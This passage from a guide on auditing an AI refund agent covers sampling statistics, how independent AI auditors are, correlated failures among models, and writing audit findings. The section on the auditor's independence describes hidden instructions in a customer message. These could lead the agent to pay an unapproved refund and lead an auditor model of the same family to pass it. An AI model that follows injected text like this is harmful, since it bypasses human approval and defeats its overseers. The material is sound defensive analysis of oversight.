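Sensitivity and specificity estimated from a validation sample are uncertain. Suppose people label 400 refunds and find 5 deviations. The model flagged 4 of those deviations and 8 of the 395 compliant refunds. This gives the same 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, but with only 5 deviations, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 28% to over 99%. The interval for specificity is about 96% to 99%.

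At the lower end of the specificity range, the formula gives a negative deviation rate, which is impossible. With the lowest sensitivity and the highest specificity, it gives almost 8%, above R-1's tolerable rate of 5%. Sensitivity and specificity are unlikely to both be at their extremes, so this range is too wide. The auditor can get a more realistic range by simulating many plausible pairs of sensitivity and specificity, applying the formula to each, and reporting the middle 95% of the results.

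The result is clearer from the 400 human labels alone. With 5 deviations among 400 refunds, the upper limit on the deviation rate is about 2.6% at 95% confidence, well below 5%.

Another method does not rely on the two error rates. People read all 368 flagged tickets and confirm 126 deviations, then read a random sample of 300 unflagged tickets. If the sample contains no deviations, they can say with 95% confidence that the 11,894 unflagged refunds contain at most 118. The total is then no more than 244, or 2.0% of all refunds. One deviation in the sample would raise this limit, and the chance of finding at least one is about 54%.

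### Coverage, cost and speed

An auditor who only needs to test whether R-1's deviation rate is below 5% can read the plain sample of 93 tickets in about 15.5 hours, compared with 111 hours for the 368 flagged and 300 unflagged tickets. But in the hypothetical, a random sample of 93 would contain only about one deviation on average, while the flagged tickets contain 126. To find all 157, people would have to read every ticket, which would take more than 2,000 hours. A retailer that wants to recover money or find out who bypassed R-1 therefore has good reason to use the model.

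Examining more items can also reveal patterns. The PCAOB notes that analysing all of a company's sales may reveal a risk connected with one customer or location. Similarly, the flagged refunds might have the same approver, which an auditor would find hard to notice from a single deviation.

A model can also check tickets during the audit period. The agent pays about 68 refunds above $500 a day, so at a flag rate of 3%, a person would have about two tickets a day to review. If supervisors stopped approving refunds altogether, a model with 80% sensitivity would flag about 54 of that day's 68, making the breakdown obvious by the next morning.

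These benefits depend on how often the model makes errors on the actual task. The models that Dai and colleagues tested as readers made many errors.

### Grading the auditor's independence

A model that the auditor uses to read tickets may share weaknesses with the agent it is checking. For example, a customer's message might contain hidden instructions that make the agent issue a refund without approval. If the auditor's model belongs to the same family, the same text may make it pass the refund.

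In a framework first posted in September 2026 and since revised, Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 in three respects:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Technical components that auditor and agent share | Who could alter the evidence undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model version, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent, if the evidence is its own report |
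| 1 | Another team with the same reporting line | Some tools, safety filters or hosting, with a different model version | The company or its provider, if the evidence is an ordinary log |
| 2 | A separate firm that the company pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before signing it |
| 3 | A third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays the auditor | No AI components, and the auditor has its own route to the data | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced the record |

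An audit's overall grade is its lowest individual grade. In the refund case, an outside firm that the retailer pays would get 2 for control. A model from another vendor, with different tools, would get 2 for shared components. But the retailer runs the system that holds the approval tickets, so the evidence, and therefore the whole audit, would probably get 1. If the firm used the same model and setup as the agent, the overall grade would fall to 0.

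If a vendor won't disclose which model its audit software uses, the grade for shared components can't be higher than 1. A person who rereads a ticket shares none of the agent's components and counts as grade 3 for that check. Ghanem and Al-Bander also require a named person, not an AI system, to issue the audit opinion.

Ghanem and Al-Bander want reports to give all three grades because the lowest grade alone leaves out a lot. In their calculations, audits with an overall grade of 1 detected from 0% to 51.6% of the type of fault they were worst at finding. The grades also don't show whether the records are complete, so auditors have to state that separately.

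### A model of shared failures

The grades for shared components are based on a model from reliability engineering, the study of how equipment fails. If two backup pumps share a power supply and it fails, both stop, and a third pump on the same supply would stop too. In the same way, a shared component may cause several AI systems to miss the same fault. Otherwise, in the model, the systems miss or catch the fault independently of each other.

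Let *γ* be the chance of a shared miss, and *q* the chance that a system misses a fault for its own reasons when there is no shared miss. The chance that *k* systems all miss the fault is:

> *γ* + (1 − *γ*) × *q*<sup>*k*</sup>

Adding more systems shrinks *q*<sup>*k*</sup>, but the total can't fall below *γ*.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply this to a hypothetical agent that matches invoices with orders and deliveries. An internal audit team checks it with a second agent from the same model family. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that each agent misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses are shared, so *γ* is 9% and *q* is about 1.1%. Out of 1,000 faults, the first agent misses 100, and the second catches about 10 of those (9.9% before rounding). They also assume that the team reports 60% of the faults the second agent catches. The audit therefore reports 5.9% of the faults the first agent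 missed (0.6 × 9.9%).

The 5.9% was calculated from assumptions, not measured on real agents. It ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if the shared proportion varies from 80% to 95% and the reporting rate from 40% to 80%. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn against quoting such figures as expected detection rates for any real system. The calculation also leaves out faults that the human team might find by itself and covers only types of fault that leave a trace in ordinary logs.

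The same calculations suggest that sharing a model family with the agent can matter more than who employs the auditor. An outside firm that uses the agent's model family detects 8.9% of the type of fault it is worst at finding. An internal team with different technology and better-protected records detects 51.6%, or 30.6% under a less favourable assumption. These figures also depend on values that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose.

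Taiko Toeda, who replicated the calculations, raised a more basic objection. Systems that share no components may still miss the same faults because those faults are hard to spot. Suppose each system misses 10% of faults, and any two systems' misses have a correlation of 0.44. The shared-component model then predicts that 4.64% of faults would be missed by all nine systems. A model based on difficulty fits the same figures but predicts 0.94%, and that share keeps falling toward zero as more systems are added. Researchers would need results from at least three systems on the same faults to tell the two explanations apart.

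The shared-failure model doesn't count false flags, so a system that flagged everything would get a perfect score. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore ask auditors who have measured their own performance to report the false-flag rate with the detection rate. In the hypothetical ticket example, the auditor would report that the model flagged 80% of deviations and 2% of compliant refunds.

### Why nine models can count as two

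Ghanem and Al-Bander used a result from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) to estimate how often models from different vendors fail together. Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer among 100 people.

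All nine models were wrong on the same 51 pairs. Kohli calculates that this would have happened on fewer than one pair if their errors had been independent. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Using the same design-effect formula as for calls in one session, the nine votes carried as much information as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.07 to 2.31.

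The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong on about one pair in eleven. More models would have added little, since panels of five provided 1.96 effective votes on average. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the more accurate models, but the methods tested closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of nine independent voters.

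Ghanem and Al-Bander rounded 2.18 down to 2, which raises the correlation from 0.391 to about 0.44. In their model, 46% of misses are then shared, compared with about 42% without rounding. They describe applying this result to audits as indicative, not established.

That caution is reasonable. Kohli drew a third of the sentence pairs from those on which people disagreed most, so many of the "wrong" answers were debatable. Whether a ticket names $742 is much less debatable, and models might make fewer shared errors when checking it. But a misleading message in a ticket could still cause several models to err at once.

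An auditor who uses two models could have a person read a random sample of the refunds that both models passed. This is a more useful second check than comparing the deviations each model misses in the validation sample. That sample has only 5 deviations among 400 tickets, so the comparison would show little about how often both models miss the same deviation.

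## Evaluating exceptions

An exception may have a good explanation, and even a confirmed deviation can mean anything from one tired supervisor to a fault in every refund since an update. The auditor of R-1 works through the exceptions in this order:

1. Confirm the facts with the control's owner, here the head of the refund desk.
2. Classify each exception under the criteria.
3. Count the deviations and calculate the upper limit, the highest deviation rate still consistent with the sample at the chosen confidence level.
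4. Find the cause.
5. Look for the same cause in refunds outside the sample.
6. Judge how serious the failure is.

The count comes before the cause because people are tempted to leave out a deviation once they understand it.

### Confirming and classifying

The auditor gives the head of the refund desk the payment reference, the ticket and the attribute that seems to have failed, and asks for any record that would change the result. A supervisor may have recorded her approval on a second ticket that the auditor missed, but the approval must date from before the payment. If she writes in August that she would have approved the refund, her email doesn't change the result, because R-1 requires her to have approved it.

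Some apparent failures turn out at this stage not to be failures. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international sampling standard, gives an example from accounts. If a customer reports owing less than the company's books show only because a payment was still in transit, the books are not in error. For R-1, a ticket system with a fast clock could make a valid approval look late.

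Auditors usually recheck only the exceptions, which can bias the result. If the auditor corrects every refund wrongly marked as a failure but never rereads the ones wrongly passed, the final count of failures will tend to be too low. A second person should therefore reread some of the refunds that passed.

The sample from January to March contains no exceptions. The sample from April to June contains three, and all three remain exceptions. In two cases the agent paid more than the supervisor had approved, so both refunds are deviations under the criteria. The third refund has no ticket.

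The auditor counts a refund as one deviation even if it fails on several attributes, such as the amount and the payee. Under a similar PCAOB rule, the auditor treats controls that work only in combination as a single procedure and evaluates their deviations together.

### Missing evidence

Suppose the retailer can't show that the ticket system kept every ticket from the week of the third refund. A supervisor may have approved the refund on a ticket that the system later lost, or nobody may have approved it.

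Under paragraph .40 of AS 2315, the PCAOB's sampling standard, the auditor ordinarily counts an item they can't test as a deviation. ISAE 3402, the international standard for reports on service providers' controls, is firmer. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition, *Assurance Reports on Controls at a Service Organization* (2022), requires the auditor to treat the item as a deviation if no suitable alternative test is possible. Zhao and colleagues would instead call the refund undecidable. In their email case, they argue that reporting a violation would be an error because an approval missing from the surviving records may still have existed.

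Counting the refund as a deviation prevents a company from improving its result by losing records. Otherwise, a refund desk with ten unapproved refunds would get a better result by deleting the tickets than by handing them over. Calling the refund undecidable keeps the auditor from making an accusation against the supervisor that the evidence doesn't support, and from giving readers a false statement about what happened.

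The auditor can use both. Paragraph .40 applies only "for the purpose of evaluating the sample", so it doesn't require anyone to state that the refund went out without approval. In R-1's worksheet, an undecidable refund counts towards the deviation rate, but the auditor lists it separately and identifies the missing record.

The auditor also calculates the result without the missing ticket, to see whether the ticket changes the conclusion. The Government Accountability Office audits the US federal government, and its *Financial Audit Manual*, GAO (2026), says that an auditor may not need to examine a missing item if treating it as a deviation wouldn't change the conclusion. If it would, the auditor should look for other evidence. For example, a sample of 93 with one deviation and one missing ticket would pass if the missing ticket were left out but fail if it counted as a deviation, so searching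 for the approval in email or a system backup would be worthwhile.

The reason a record is missing also matters. When auditors can't examine an item in a test of amounts, the PCAOB requires them to consider whether the reason affects fraud risk or their view of the integrity of managers or staff. One ticket lost in a storage failure raises few such concerns. If several missing tickets all belonged to the same supervisor, the auditor would have to ask who could delete them.

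### Calculating the upper limit

The PCAOB treats the deviation rate in the sample as the best estimate of the rate in the population. For April to June, the sample rate is 3 in 93, or 3.2%, below the 5% tolerable rate. But the rate in a sample of 93 can easily be lower than the rate in the population, so the auditor also needs an upper limit for the population rate.

To find it, the auditor imagines higher and higher deviation rates and works out, for each one, how often a sample would look at least as good as the actual sample. The upper limit is the rate at which that would happen only 5% of the time. In symbols, if a sample of *n* refunds contains *x* deviations, the upper limit is the value of *p* for which

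> Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *p*<sup>*i*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = 0.05

The sum runs from *i* = 0 to *i* = *x*, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* refunds from *n*. With no deviations, only the first term remains, and the equation becomes (1 − *p*)<sup>93</sup> = 0.05, which gives 3.2%. With two deviations, it is:

> (1 − *p*)<sup>93</sup> + 93*p*(1 − *p*)<sup>92</sup> + 4,278*p*<sup>2</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>91</sup> = 0.05

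This has no simple solution, but a computer can find the answer by trial and error. In a spreadsheet, BETA.INV(0.95, *x* + 1, *n* − *x*) gives it directly.

| Deviations in 93 refunds | Rate in the sample | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3.2% |
| 1 | 1.1% | Just under 5% |
| 2 | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 8.1% |

An auditor who always uses this method will set the limit below the true rate at most 5% of the time. NIST describes a two-sided version, which also gives a lower limit, and warns that the common approximation based on the normal distribution may not be accurate enough when there are few failures. For R-1, the approximation would give an upper limit of 6.2% for three deviations instead of 8.1%. For no deviations it would give 0%, which would mean that all 7,000 refunds were good, and a sample of 93 can't prove that.

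### The result for each sub-period

From January to March, the upper limit is 3.2%, so R-1 met the criterion. From April to June, it is 8.1% with the missing ticket and 6.6% without it. Both are above 5%, so the missing ticket doesn't affect the result, and the auditor can't conclude that R-1 was effective after the April update.

So far, the auditor can't rule out that more than 5% of refunds lacked a valid approval, but the sample doesn't show that they did. A control with a true deviation rate of 3% would produce three or more deviations in a sample of 93 about half the time.

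A lower confidence level wouldn't help the retailer. GAO generally uses 90% for tests of controls because its auditors also get evidence from other tests. But a control with a 5% deviation rate would produce two or fewer deviations in 93 refunds about 15% of the time, which is more than the 10% that a 90% level allows.

Treating all 186 refunds as one sample, as the retailer might suggest, would hide the problem in the second sample. Three deviations in 186 give an upper limit of 4.1%, so R-1 would appear to pass, but only because the sample includes clean refunds from before the update. With three deviations, the limit falls below 5% once the sample reaches 153, so adding even 60 clean refunds from January to March to the second sample would be enough.

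The pooled calculation also weights the sub-periods wrongly, since the months after the update supplied half the sample but only 43% of the refunds. Even with the weights corrected, a pooled rate could mislead the board. The rate for the full six months may well be below 5%, but the auditor and the board had agreed to judge the sub-periods separately because the update might have changed how R-1 worked. The FRC allows auditors to apply a sample's results only to the group from which they drew it. A conclusion about the whole population has to take account of every group.

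GAO makes a similar point about organisations with several locations. One population may be enough if the locations share a single control system. But if staff at each location can make significant changes to the control, the auditor needs a separate sample and a separate evaluation for each location. The same reasoning applies to R-1, although it changed over time instead of between locations.

### Finding the cause

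In both overpaid refunds, the agent paid more than a supervisor had approved. This happened because the April update let the agent change an amount after approval and pay the new amount without another approval.

The auditor should test this explanation before accepting it. On a copy of the system, a supervisor approves a $600 test refund, and the agent then changes the amount to $650. If the updated version pays $650 and the previous version blocks the payment, the update is very likely the cause. If both versions pay $650, the fault is older than the update, and the auditor should re-examine the January to March refunds even though the sample from those months was clean.

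Other deviations have more ordinary causes. GAO mentions changes in key staff, seasonal swings in the number of transactions, and human error. The PCAOB asks auditors to consider whether deviations are errors or deliberate acts, and whether staff misunderstood the instructions or were careless. Auditors ordinarily have to consider wider implications for a deliberate act than for an error. Here, the auditor checks whether the same payees keep receiving increased refunds, since someone may have found a way to get the agent to raise an amount after a supervisor has approved it.

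The auditor also needs to find out why the update went live with this fault. If nobody approved the update, the retailer's control over changes failed as well. If someone approved it after a test in which the amounts never changed, the test was too narrow. If the retailer then corrects the agent's code but not the test, the next update could go live with the same kind of mistake.

The update doesn't explain the missing ticket. The auditor looks for its cause separately, for example by checking the ticket numbers from that week for other gaps.

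### Looking for the same cause elsewhere

When several deviations share a feature, the FRC suggests that the auditor may identify every item in the population with that feature and test those items too. For R-1, the agent log holds both the amount the agent submitted for approval and the amount it later sent for payment. A program can compare the two and list the refunds that the agent changed after approval.

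The program finds 340 such refunds, all made after the update. Someone reads all the tickets, which takes about 57 hours, and finds that 50 of the refunds had approval for the amount paid and 290 did not.

The 290 refunds are 5.5% of the 5,262 paid from April to June, more than the 263 that the 5% rate would allow. Unlike the sample, this count shows directly that R-1 failed the criterion, so no confidence level is needed. The count is a minimum because the program would have missed any changes the harness failed to log, and other refunds may have failed for different reasons.

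The sample understated the problem. At a rate of 5.5%, a sample of 93 should contain about five such deviations, but it contained only two. At that rate, about one sample in nine contains two or fewer. The sample's estimate of 3.2% was below the tolerable rate, but it was too low. There was about a 3% chance that the sample would contain one deviation or none, in which case R-1 would have passed.

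The retailer should also find out whether other agents use the same update. Those agents are outside this audit, but their approval steps for customer credits or supplier payments could have the same fault.

### Why the chosen refunds stay out of the rate

The auditor also examined every refund above $10,000 and every refund missing from the agent log. The results now fall into five groups:

| Refunds | Examined | Result | What the result applies to |
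|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, January to March | 93 | No deviations | All 7,000 refunds in that list |
| Random sample, April to June | 93 | 2 deviations, 1 missing ticket | All 5,262 refunds in that list |
| Changed after approval | All 340 | 290 deviations | Those 340, and a minimum for April to June |
| Above $10,000 | All 40 | All approved | Those 40 |
| Missing from the agent log | All 98 | 7 not approved | Those 98 |

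Projection means applying a result from tested items to untested ones. Auditors can project from a random sample, but not from refunds they chose for a particular reason. Of the 340 changed refunds, 85% were deviations. Projecting that rate to all 5,262 refunds would give about 4,500 unapproved refunds, but this estimate would be unreliable because the auditor looked only at refunds the agent had changed.

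The same mistake can flatter a control, for example if someone projected the perfect result for the 40 largest refunds to all the others.

The auditor read all 98 unlogged refunds, so does not need to project from a sample. Seven lacked approval and are deviations from R-1, whatever the random samples showed. The other 91 had approval, so a missing log entry did not usually mean that the agent had skipped the approval step.

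The auditor can add up confirmed deviations, as long as nobody treats the total as an estimated rate. There are at least 297, from the 290 changed refunds and the 7 unlogged ones. The 290 include the two overpaid refunds in the sample.

### Reasons the retailer may give for discounting a deviation

The head of the refund desk may say that the two overpayments were isolated errors. The standards allow for an anomaly, which the FRC defines as a deviation that is "demonstrably not representative" of the population, but the FRC expects anomalies only in extremely rare circumstances. It requires the auditor to do additional work and obtain a high degree of certainty that the deviation doesn't affect the other items. ISAE 3402, in the edition from the Malaysian Institute of Accountants, requires the same degree of certainty.

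The standards are so strict because a deviation found in a random sample is usually not the only one. If only one of the 5,262 refunds had been wrong, a random sample of 93 would have had a 1.8% chance of including it. If only two had been wrong, the chance of drawing both would have been about one in 3,200. To establish that a deviation was an anomaly, the auditor would have to find a cause that could have affected only that refund and show that it caused the deviation. In this case, the search for the cause revealed 290 deviations.

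R-1 requires the supervisor's approval, and the supervisor never approved the amount paid, so the payment is a deviation even if it caused no harm. Lack of harm is another common answer to an exception, and it may be true. The customers may have been entitled to the larger amounts, and the PCAOB accepts that a payment without evidence of approval may still be proper. But the absence of complaints is weak evidence that no harm resulted, because customers who receive too much money have little reason to complain.

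The retailer may also point out that it has since fixed the fault. A repair in July doesn't change the result for April to June, and the auditor needs to test the repaired step separately. That test should include changing an amount after approval.

Managers sometimes say that another control, called a compensating control, would have caught the problem. Suppose the finance team compares each day's total refunds with a forecast. The auditor first asks whether this check is precise enough, because under PCAOB rules a compensating control reduces the severity of a weakness only if it would prevent or detect an error large enough to matter. There were about three unapproved changes a day, and a few small increases could easily fall within the normal variation of the daily total.

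If the check is precise enough, the auditor still has to test whether the finance team carried it out. The auditor cannot infer from an absence of errors that the check works, a rule the Center for Audit Quality (2019) also cites, so the retailer gets no credit for an untested compensating control. The auditor should also find out which records the finance team uses. If the team takes its totals from the agent log, its check would miss the 98 unlogged refunds.

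Even a precise and well-tested compensating control wouldn't change the result for R-1, which is what the board asked about. It could change the answer to a broader question, such as whether the retailer prevented improper refunds. Under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3402, an auditor who finds deviations may accept them as within the expected rate, test the control or other controls further, or conclude that the control failed. Other controls matter there because the auditor's conclusion is about a control objective, which several controls may serve.

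The retailer might ask for a tolerable rate of 10%, since the 8.1% upper limit would then pass. GAO's manual has a second table, based on a 10% rate, for some samples that fail at 5%, but it applies only to controls over financial reporting. An auditor who had planned to rely heavily on such a control may then rely on it less and adjust the other tests of the accounts to compensate. For controls over legal compliance or operations, GAO tells the auditor to conclude that the control is not effective. R-1 resembles these more closely, because no later test of the accounts would make up for a weaker conclusion about approvals.

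### Extending the sample until it passes

After a bad result, the retailer may argue that the sample was unlucky and ask for a larger one. The FRC lists enlarging the sample as one possible response when the first sample has not given a reasonable basis for a conclusion. The risk is that the auditor then evaluates the larger sample as if it had been planned from the start.

For example, an auditor who extends a sample of 59 to 93 after finding one deviation has about a 7.5% chance of passing a control with a true deviation rate of 5%, as calculated when choosing R-1's sample size. That figure combines two ways to pass:

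| Route to a pass | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| No deviations in the first 59 | 0.95<sup>59</sup> | 4.8% |
| One in the first 59, then none in the next 34 | 59 × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>58</sup> × 0.95<sup>34</sup> | 2.6% |
| Either route | | 7.5% |

(The first two figures add up to 7.5% before rounding.) The auditor meant to accept at most a 5% risk of passing such a control, and the second chance increased that risk by half.

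Extending the sample more times raises the risk further. A control can pass with up to two deviations in a sample planned at 124 refunds, or three in one planned at 153. An auditor who starts with 59 refunds, extends to 93, 124 and then 153 if needed, and passes the control at the first opportunity would have about a 10.6% chance of passing one with a 5% deviation rate. Each result looks valid by itself, and a reader who sees only the final sample of 153 can't tell that the auditor tried three smaller ones first.

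GAO tells auditors not to use its standard tables or the formulas in certain audit software to evaluate additional items. Auditors should generally consult a sampling specialist before selecting them. The specialist can calculate limits that account for auditors having already seen the earlier results.

GAO suggests that auditors may keep testing a control after it has failed if they need to estimate the deviation rate to judge how serious the problem is. In the April to June sample, the auditor could have stopped at the second deviation, since the plan allowed only one. Reading the remaining refund tickets helps show how large the problem is and whether it has more than one cause.

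A larger random sample can no longer change the result for R-1. If the auditor drew another 60 refunds and all had valid approvals, the ordinary calculation for 3 deviations in 153 would give an upper limit just below 5%, but the 290 confirmed deviations would still be 5.5% of the refunds.

### Judging severity

R-1's failure from April to June could be a minor problem or a reason to switch off the agent. The PCAOB has auditors judge a weakness by whether an error has a reasonable chance of getting past the company's controls and how large that error could be. The PCAOB's rules concern errors in financial statements, so for R-1 the auditor substitutes improper payments.

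The severity of a control weakness doesn't depend on whether an error has occurred. An unlocked safe is a serious weakness even if nobody opens it. The auditor doesn't have to express the likelihood of an error as a percentage.

For the changed refunds, the likelihood is high because the agent paid an unapproved amount about three times a day for three months and will continue until someone repairs the fault. The PCAOB also asks how susceptible the assets are to loss or fraud. Refunds are susceptible to both because they send money to people outside the company, some of whom may learn to exploit the fault.

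The possible magnitude is harder to judge. The average overpayment so far is a poor guide because the agent could have made larger ones. The auditor had removed refunds above $10,000 from the list and found approval for all of them, so the remaining 290 came to at most $2.9 million, and the overpayments to less than that. But if nothing in the payment system would stop the agent from changing an approved $600 to $60,000, the past total understates the danger. The PCAOB also has auditors consider the expected volume of future transactions, which matters if the retailer plans to let the agent handle more refunds.

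The auditor then considers the weaknesses together, because several that affect the same account can be serious in combination even if each seems minor. The auditor found the changed refunds through the agent log, but the log had omitted 98 payments. A search of the log would have missed an unapproved change to any unlogged refund, which makes both weaknesses more serious. By contrast, the missing ticket may have no wider significance if the retailer can trace it to a single storage fault.

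### When one deviation is enough

The PCAOB doesn't expect a control to work without deviation, because internal control gives reasonable assurance, not certainty. That makes sense for refunds, where the retailer can ask for the money back or accept the loss, and a low rate of small mistakes may cost less than preventing every one.

A tolerable deviation rate makes less sense for an action that nobody can undo. Suppose another agent permanently deletes customer records, and a person has to approve each deletion. Out of 1,000 deletions, one goes ahead without approval and destroys the only copy of the evidence in a lawsuit. The deviation rate is 0.1%, far below any tolerable rate discussed so far, but the control has allowed the very harm it was meant to prevent. No later control can compensate, because an alert sent a minute afterwards can't bring the records back.

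The auditor has to judge an exception's likelihood and magnitude together. A 0.1% chance of a $50 overpayment costs an average of five cents each time the agent acts, while the same chance of a $20 million loss costs an average of $20,000, and a single loss of that size could put the company out of business.

The auditor and the board should therefore decide before testing that one unapproved deletion fails the control. Random sampling is then a poor test, because a clean sample of 93 would still be consistent with about 30 unapproved deletions among the 1,000. The auditor has to check every deletion against a complete record from a second writer, and test whether the system refuses to delete anything without approval.

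## Writing findings and the report

The auditor of R-1 knows that the agent paid 290 refunds at unapproved amounts and must explain this to a board that has never seen the ticket system. A finding is a reported conclusion that compares what the auditor found with the criteria and gives the cause, effect and evidence.

### The parts of a finding

Auditors of US government programs follow GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024), known as the Yellow Book, so using it for a retailer is again an analogy. A finding under the Yellow Book has four elements:

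- Criteria: what should have happened.
- Condition: what did happen.
- Cause: why the two differ.
- Effect: the harm or risk that follows.

GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* says auditors should develop these elements as far as the audit's objectives require. (GAGAS stands for generally accepted government auditing standards.) If the board had asked only whether R-1 met the 5% rate, the auditor could have reported the failure without its cause. But the retailer has to repair R-1, so it needs to know why R-1 failed.

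Graduate School USA's *Audit Findings*, a lesson for government auditors, defines findings as favourable or unfavourable determinations about performance.

A recommendation follows from the four elements and should address the cause. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) lets its members recommend an action, ask managers for a plan, or agree on one with them. Under the IIA's *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), internal auditors must also judge each finding's significance from its likelihood and impact, and rank the findings.

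The IIA also wants the auditor to identify the root cause where possible, and suggests asking "why" several times. For R-1, this may lead the auditor from the April update to the tests that failed to stop it, and the recommendation should then cover both.

### A full finding for R-1

| Element | Finding 1: refunds paid at unapproved amounts |
|---|---|
| Criteria | R-1 requires an authorised person to approve each refund above $500 before payment, and the approval must name the amount paid. The agreed tolerable rate is 5%. |
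| Condition | From 1 April to 30 June 2026, the agent paid 290 of 5,262 refunds (5.5%) at an amount that no authorised person had approved. In total, it paid $58,000 more than the approved sums. The 5,262 exclude refunds above $10,000 and refunds missing from the agent log, which the auditor tested separately. The count is a minimum, because the log may lack some changes. |
| Cause | An update on 1 April let the agent change an amount after approval and pay it without a new approval. On a test copy, the updated version paid a changed amount and the previous version blocked it. |
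| Effect | The retailer paid out $58,000 without approval, an average of $200 per refund. Some customers may have had a right to the money. The agent still makes about three such payments a day. |
| Recommendation | Block any payment that differs from the approved amount, and test this before every update. Review the 290 refunds and decide whether to recover any money. |
| Evidence | Working papers A1 (population), A2 (changed amounts), A3 (tickets), A4 (test of both versions) |

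A hurried auditor might have written this instead:

> In 85% of the refund approvals tested, the AI did not follow the approved amount, which could lead to losses. Staff should take more care when approving refunds. Management has since resolved the problem.

The 85% applies only to the 340 refunds whose amounts had changed, but a board member would think that most refunds were wrong. The board also cannot tell which rule the agent broke, when the agent broke it, or how many failures the board had agreed to tolerate.

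"The AI ignored the approved amount" does not identify the faulty update as the cause, so the retailer could replace the model and keep the update. The advice to staff would not fix the problem either, because the supervisors approved the right amounts and the agent changed them afterwards. "Could lead to losses" omits the $58,000 already lost. Unless the auditor has tested the repair, the only evidence for "resolved" is a manager's statement.

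### Evidence references

An evidence reference is a pointer exact enough for another person to retrieve the same record and repeat the check. This one is for a single refund among the 290, and its details are constructed like the rest of the case:

| Part of the reference | Example |
|---|---|
| Record identifiers | Refund RF-80417, ticket T-22916 |
| Source systems and writers | Refund records, written by the processor; ticket system, written by staff |
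| Times, with time zone | Approved 14 April 2026, 14:02:10 UTC; paid 14:09:33 UTC |
| Agent and model version | Refund agent 3.2, and the model name in the provider's response |
| Query | The full text of the search that found the refund, saved as Q2 |
| File hashes | One for the processor's file, one for the copy of the tickets |
| Tester and date | J. Okafor, 21 July 2026 |

The agent and the model need separate entries because either can change without the other. In the sample log entries from Zhao and colleagues, one field holds the agent's name and version, "doc-agent/2.4.1", and no field identifies the model. An auditor with only those entries would have to find the model version elsewhere.

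Those entries have a correlation identifier, a code that links records of the same action in different systems. R-1's tickets have no such identifier, so the tester also notes why this ticket belongs to this payment, for example because the order number and payee match and no other ticket has both.

The auditor has to give the query as the actual code or filter. A description such as "searched for changed refunds" could mean comparing the payment with the customer's original request or with the amount the agent submitted for approval, and the two searches would return different lists.

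### Tracing one sentence to its records

In an accurate report, a reader can trace the key facts and figures to the audit evidence, according to GAO's *Report Content*. Take the sentence "the agent paid 290 of 5,262 refunds (5.5%) at an amount that no authorised person had approved":

1. Working paper A1 starts with the processor's 12,400 refunds. It removes the 138 that the auditor examined in full and the 7,000 from before the update, which leaves 5,262.
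2. A2 contains the query and the 340 refunds it returned.
3. A3 has a row for each of the 340, with the ticket number, the approved amount and the amount paid. In 50 rows, an approval covers the amount paid. In the other 290, none does, and the differences in those rows add up to $58,000.
4. The row for RF-80417 shows $640 approved and $840 paid.
5. Ticket T-22916 and the processor's record contain the same two amounts.

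The two amounts come from systems that the agent can't edit. The auditor used the agent log only to help decide which tickets to read. A false log entry could therefore have kept a refund off the list of 340, but it couldn't have put a properly approved refund among the 290.

### Whether another auditor could repeat the work

Good documentation lets an experienced auditor with no connection to the work repeat it and get the same result. The IIA has a similar requirement, and its suggested format for a working paper includes the purpose, the data source, the population, the selection method, and the names of the people who did and reviewed the work.

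Before issuing the report, the team can give the files to a colleague from outside the team, who tries to reproduce the 290 and the $58,000 without asking any questions. If the colleague counts 284, the two auditors may have disagreed about six cases in which a supervisor replied "go ahead" to a changed amount. The team then has to settle those six cases using the agreed examples and record the reasons.

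If 27 of the 290 turned out to have valid approvals, the confirmed rate would drop just below 5%, and the auditor would have to reconsider the conclusion. If the error were discovered after publication, the IIA's rule on significant errors would require a prompt correction to everyone who received the original report.

If a language model read any of the tickets, the auditor keeps the model's answers as well as the prompt and settings, because running the model again may produce different answers.

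### Personal data, secrets and retention

Refund tickets contain names, addresses and sometimes health details. A harness log can also contain passwords and access keys, because the harness may record everything it sends to a tool. An auditor who pastes whole log entries into the working papers creates another copy of this data that someone could steal.

The auditor can usually refer to a record in the report instead of copying it. If they need a copy, they can black out what the test doesn't use and record separate hashes of the original and the redacted version. Replacing a phone number with its hash protects it poorly, because a program can hash every possible phone number until one matches. If the auditor finds a working access key in a log, they tell its owner immediately so the owner can cancel it. They then cite the log entry in the report without repeating the key.

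Gomez and colleagues note that access to technical records improves assurance but increases security risk. They list arrangements including tiered access, time limits and a clean room. A clean room is a controlled workspace where an auditor can read records but not remove them, so the retailer has to preserve the records itself, or nobody can repeat the work later. The auditor should take away the hashes, which are enough to show whether the preserved files have changed.

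The retention period has to cover the evidence as well as the report. The PCAOB requires auditors of listed companies to keep their documentation for seven years, while the IIA refers its members to the law and their organisation's policies. If the retailer deletes its tickets after a year, readers of the report will no longer be able to look up T-22916 unless the auditor has kept a copy.

Privacy rules may require the auditor to delete data they no longer need, such as the tickets for refunds they didn't test. But if the auditor finds that a refund has no ticket, they keep all the tickets from the period when someone could have approved it, because another person would have to search them to confirm the finding.

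### Choosing the conclusion

The IAASB's ISAE 3000 provides for four kinds of conclusion. An unmodified conclusion means that the control met the criteria in all material respects. The other three depend on what went wrong and how far it extends:

| | Material but limited | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence shows that the control failed | Qualified | Adverse |
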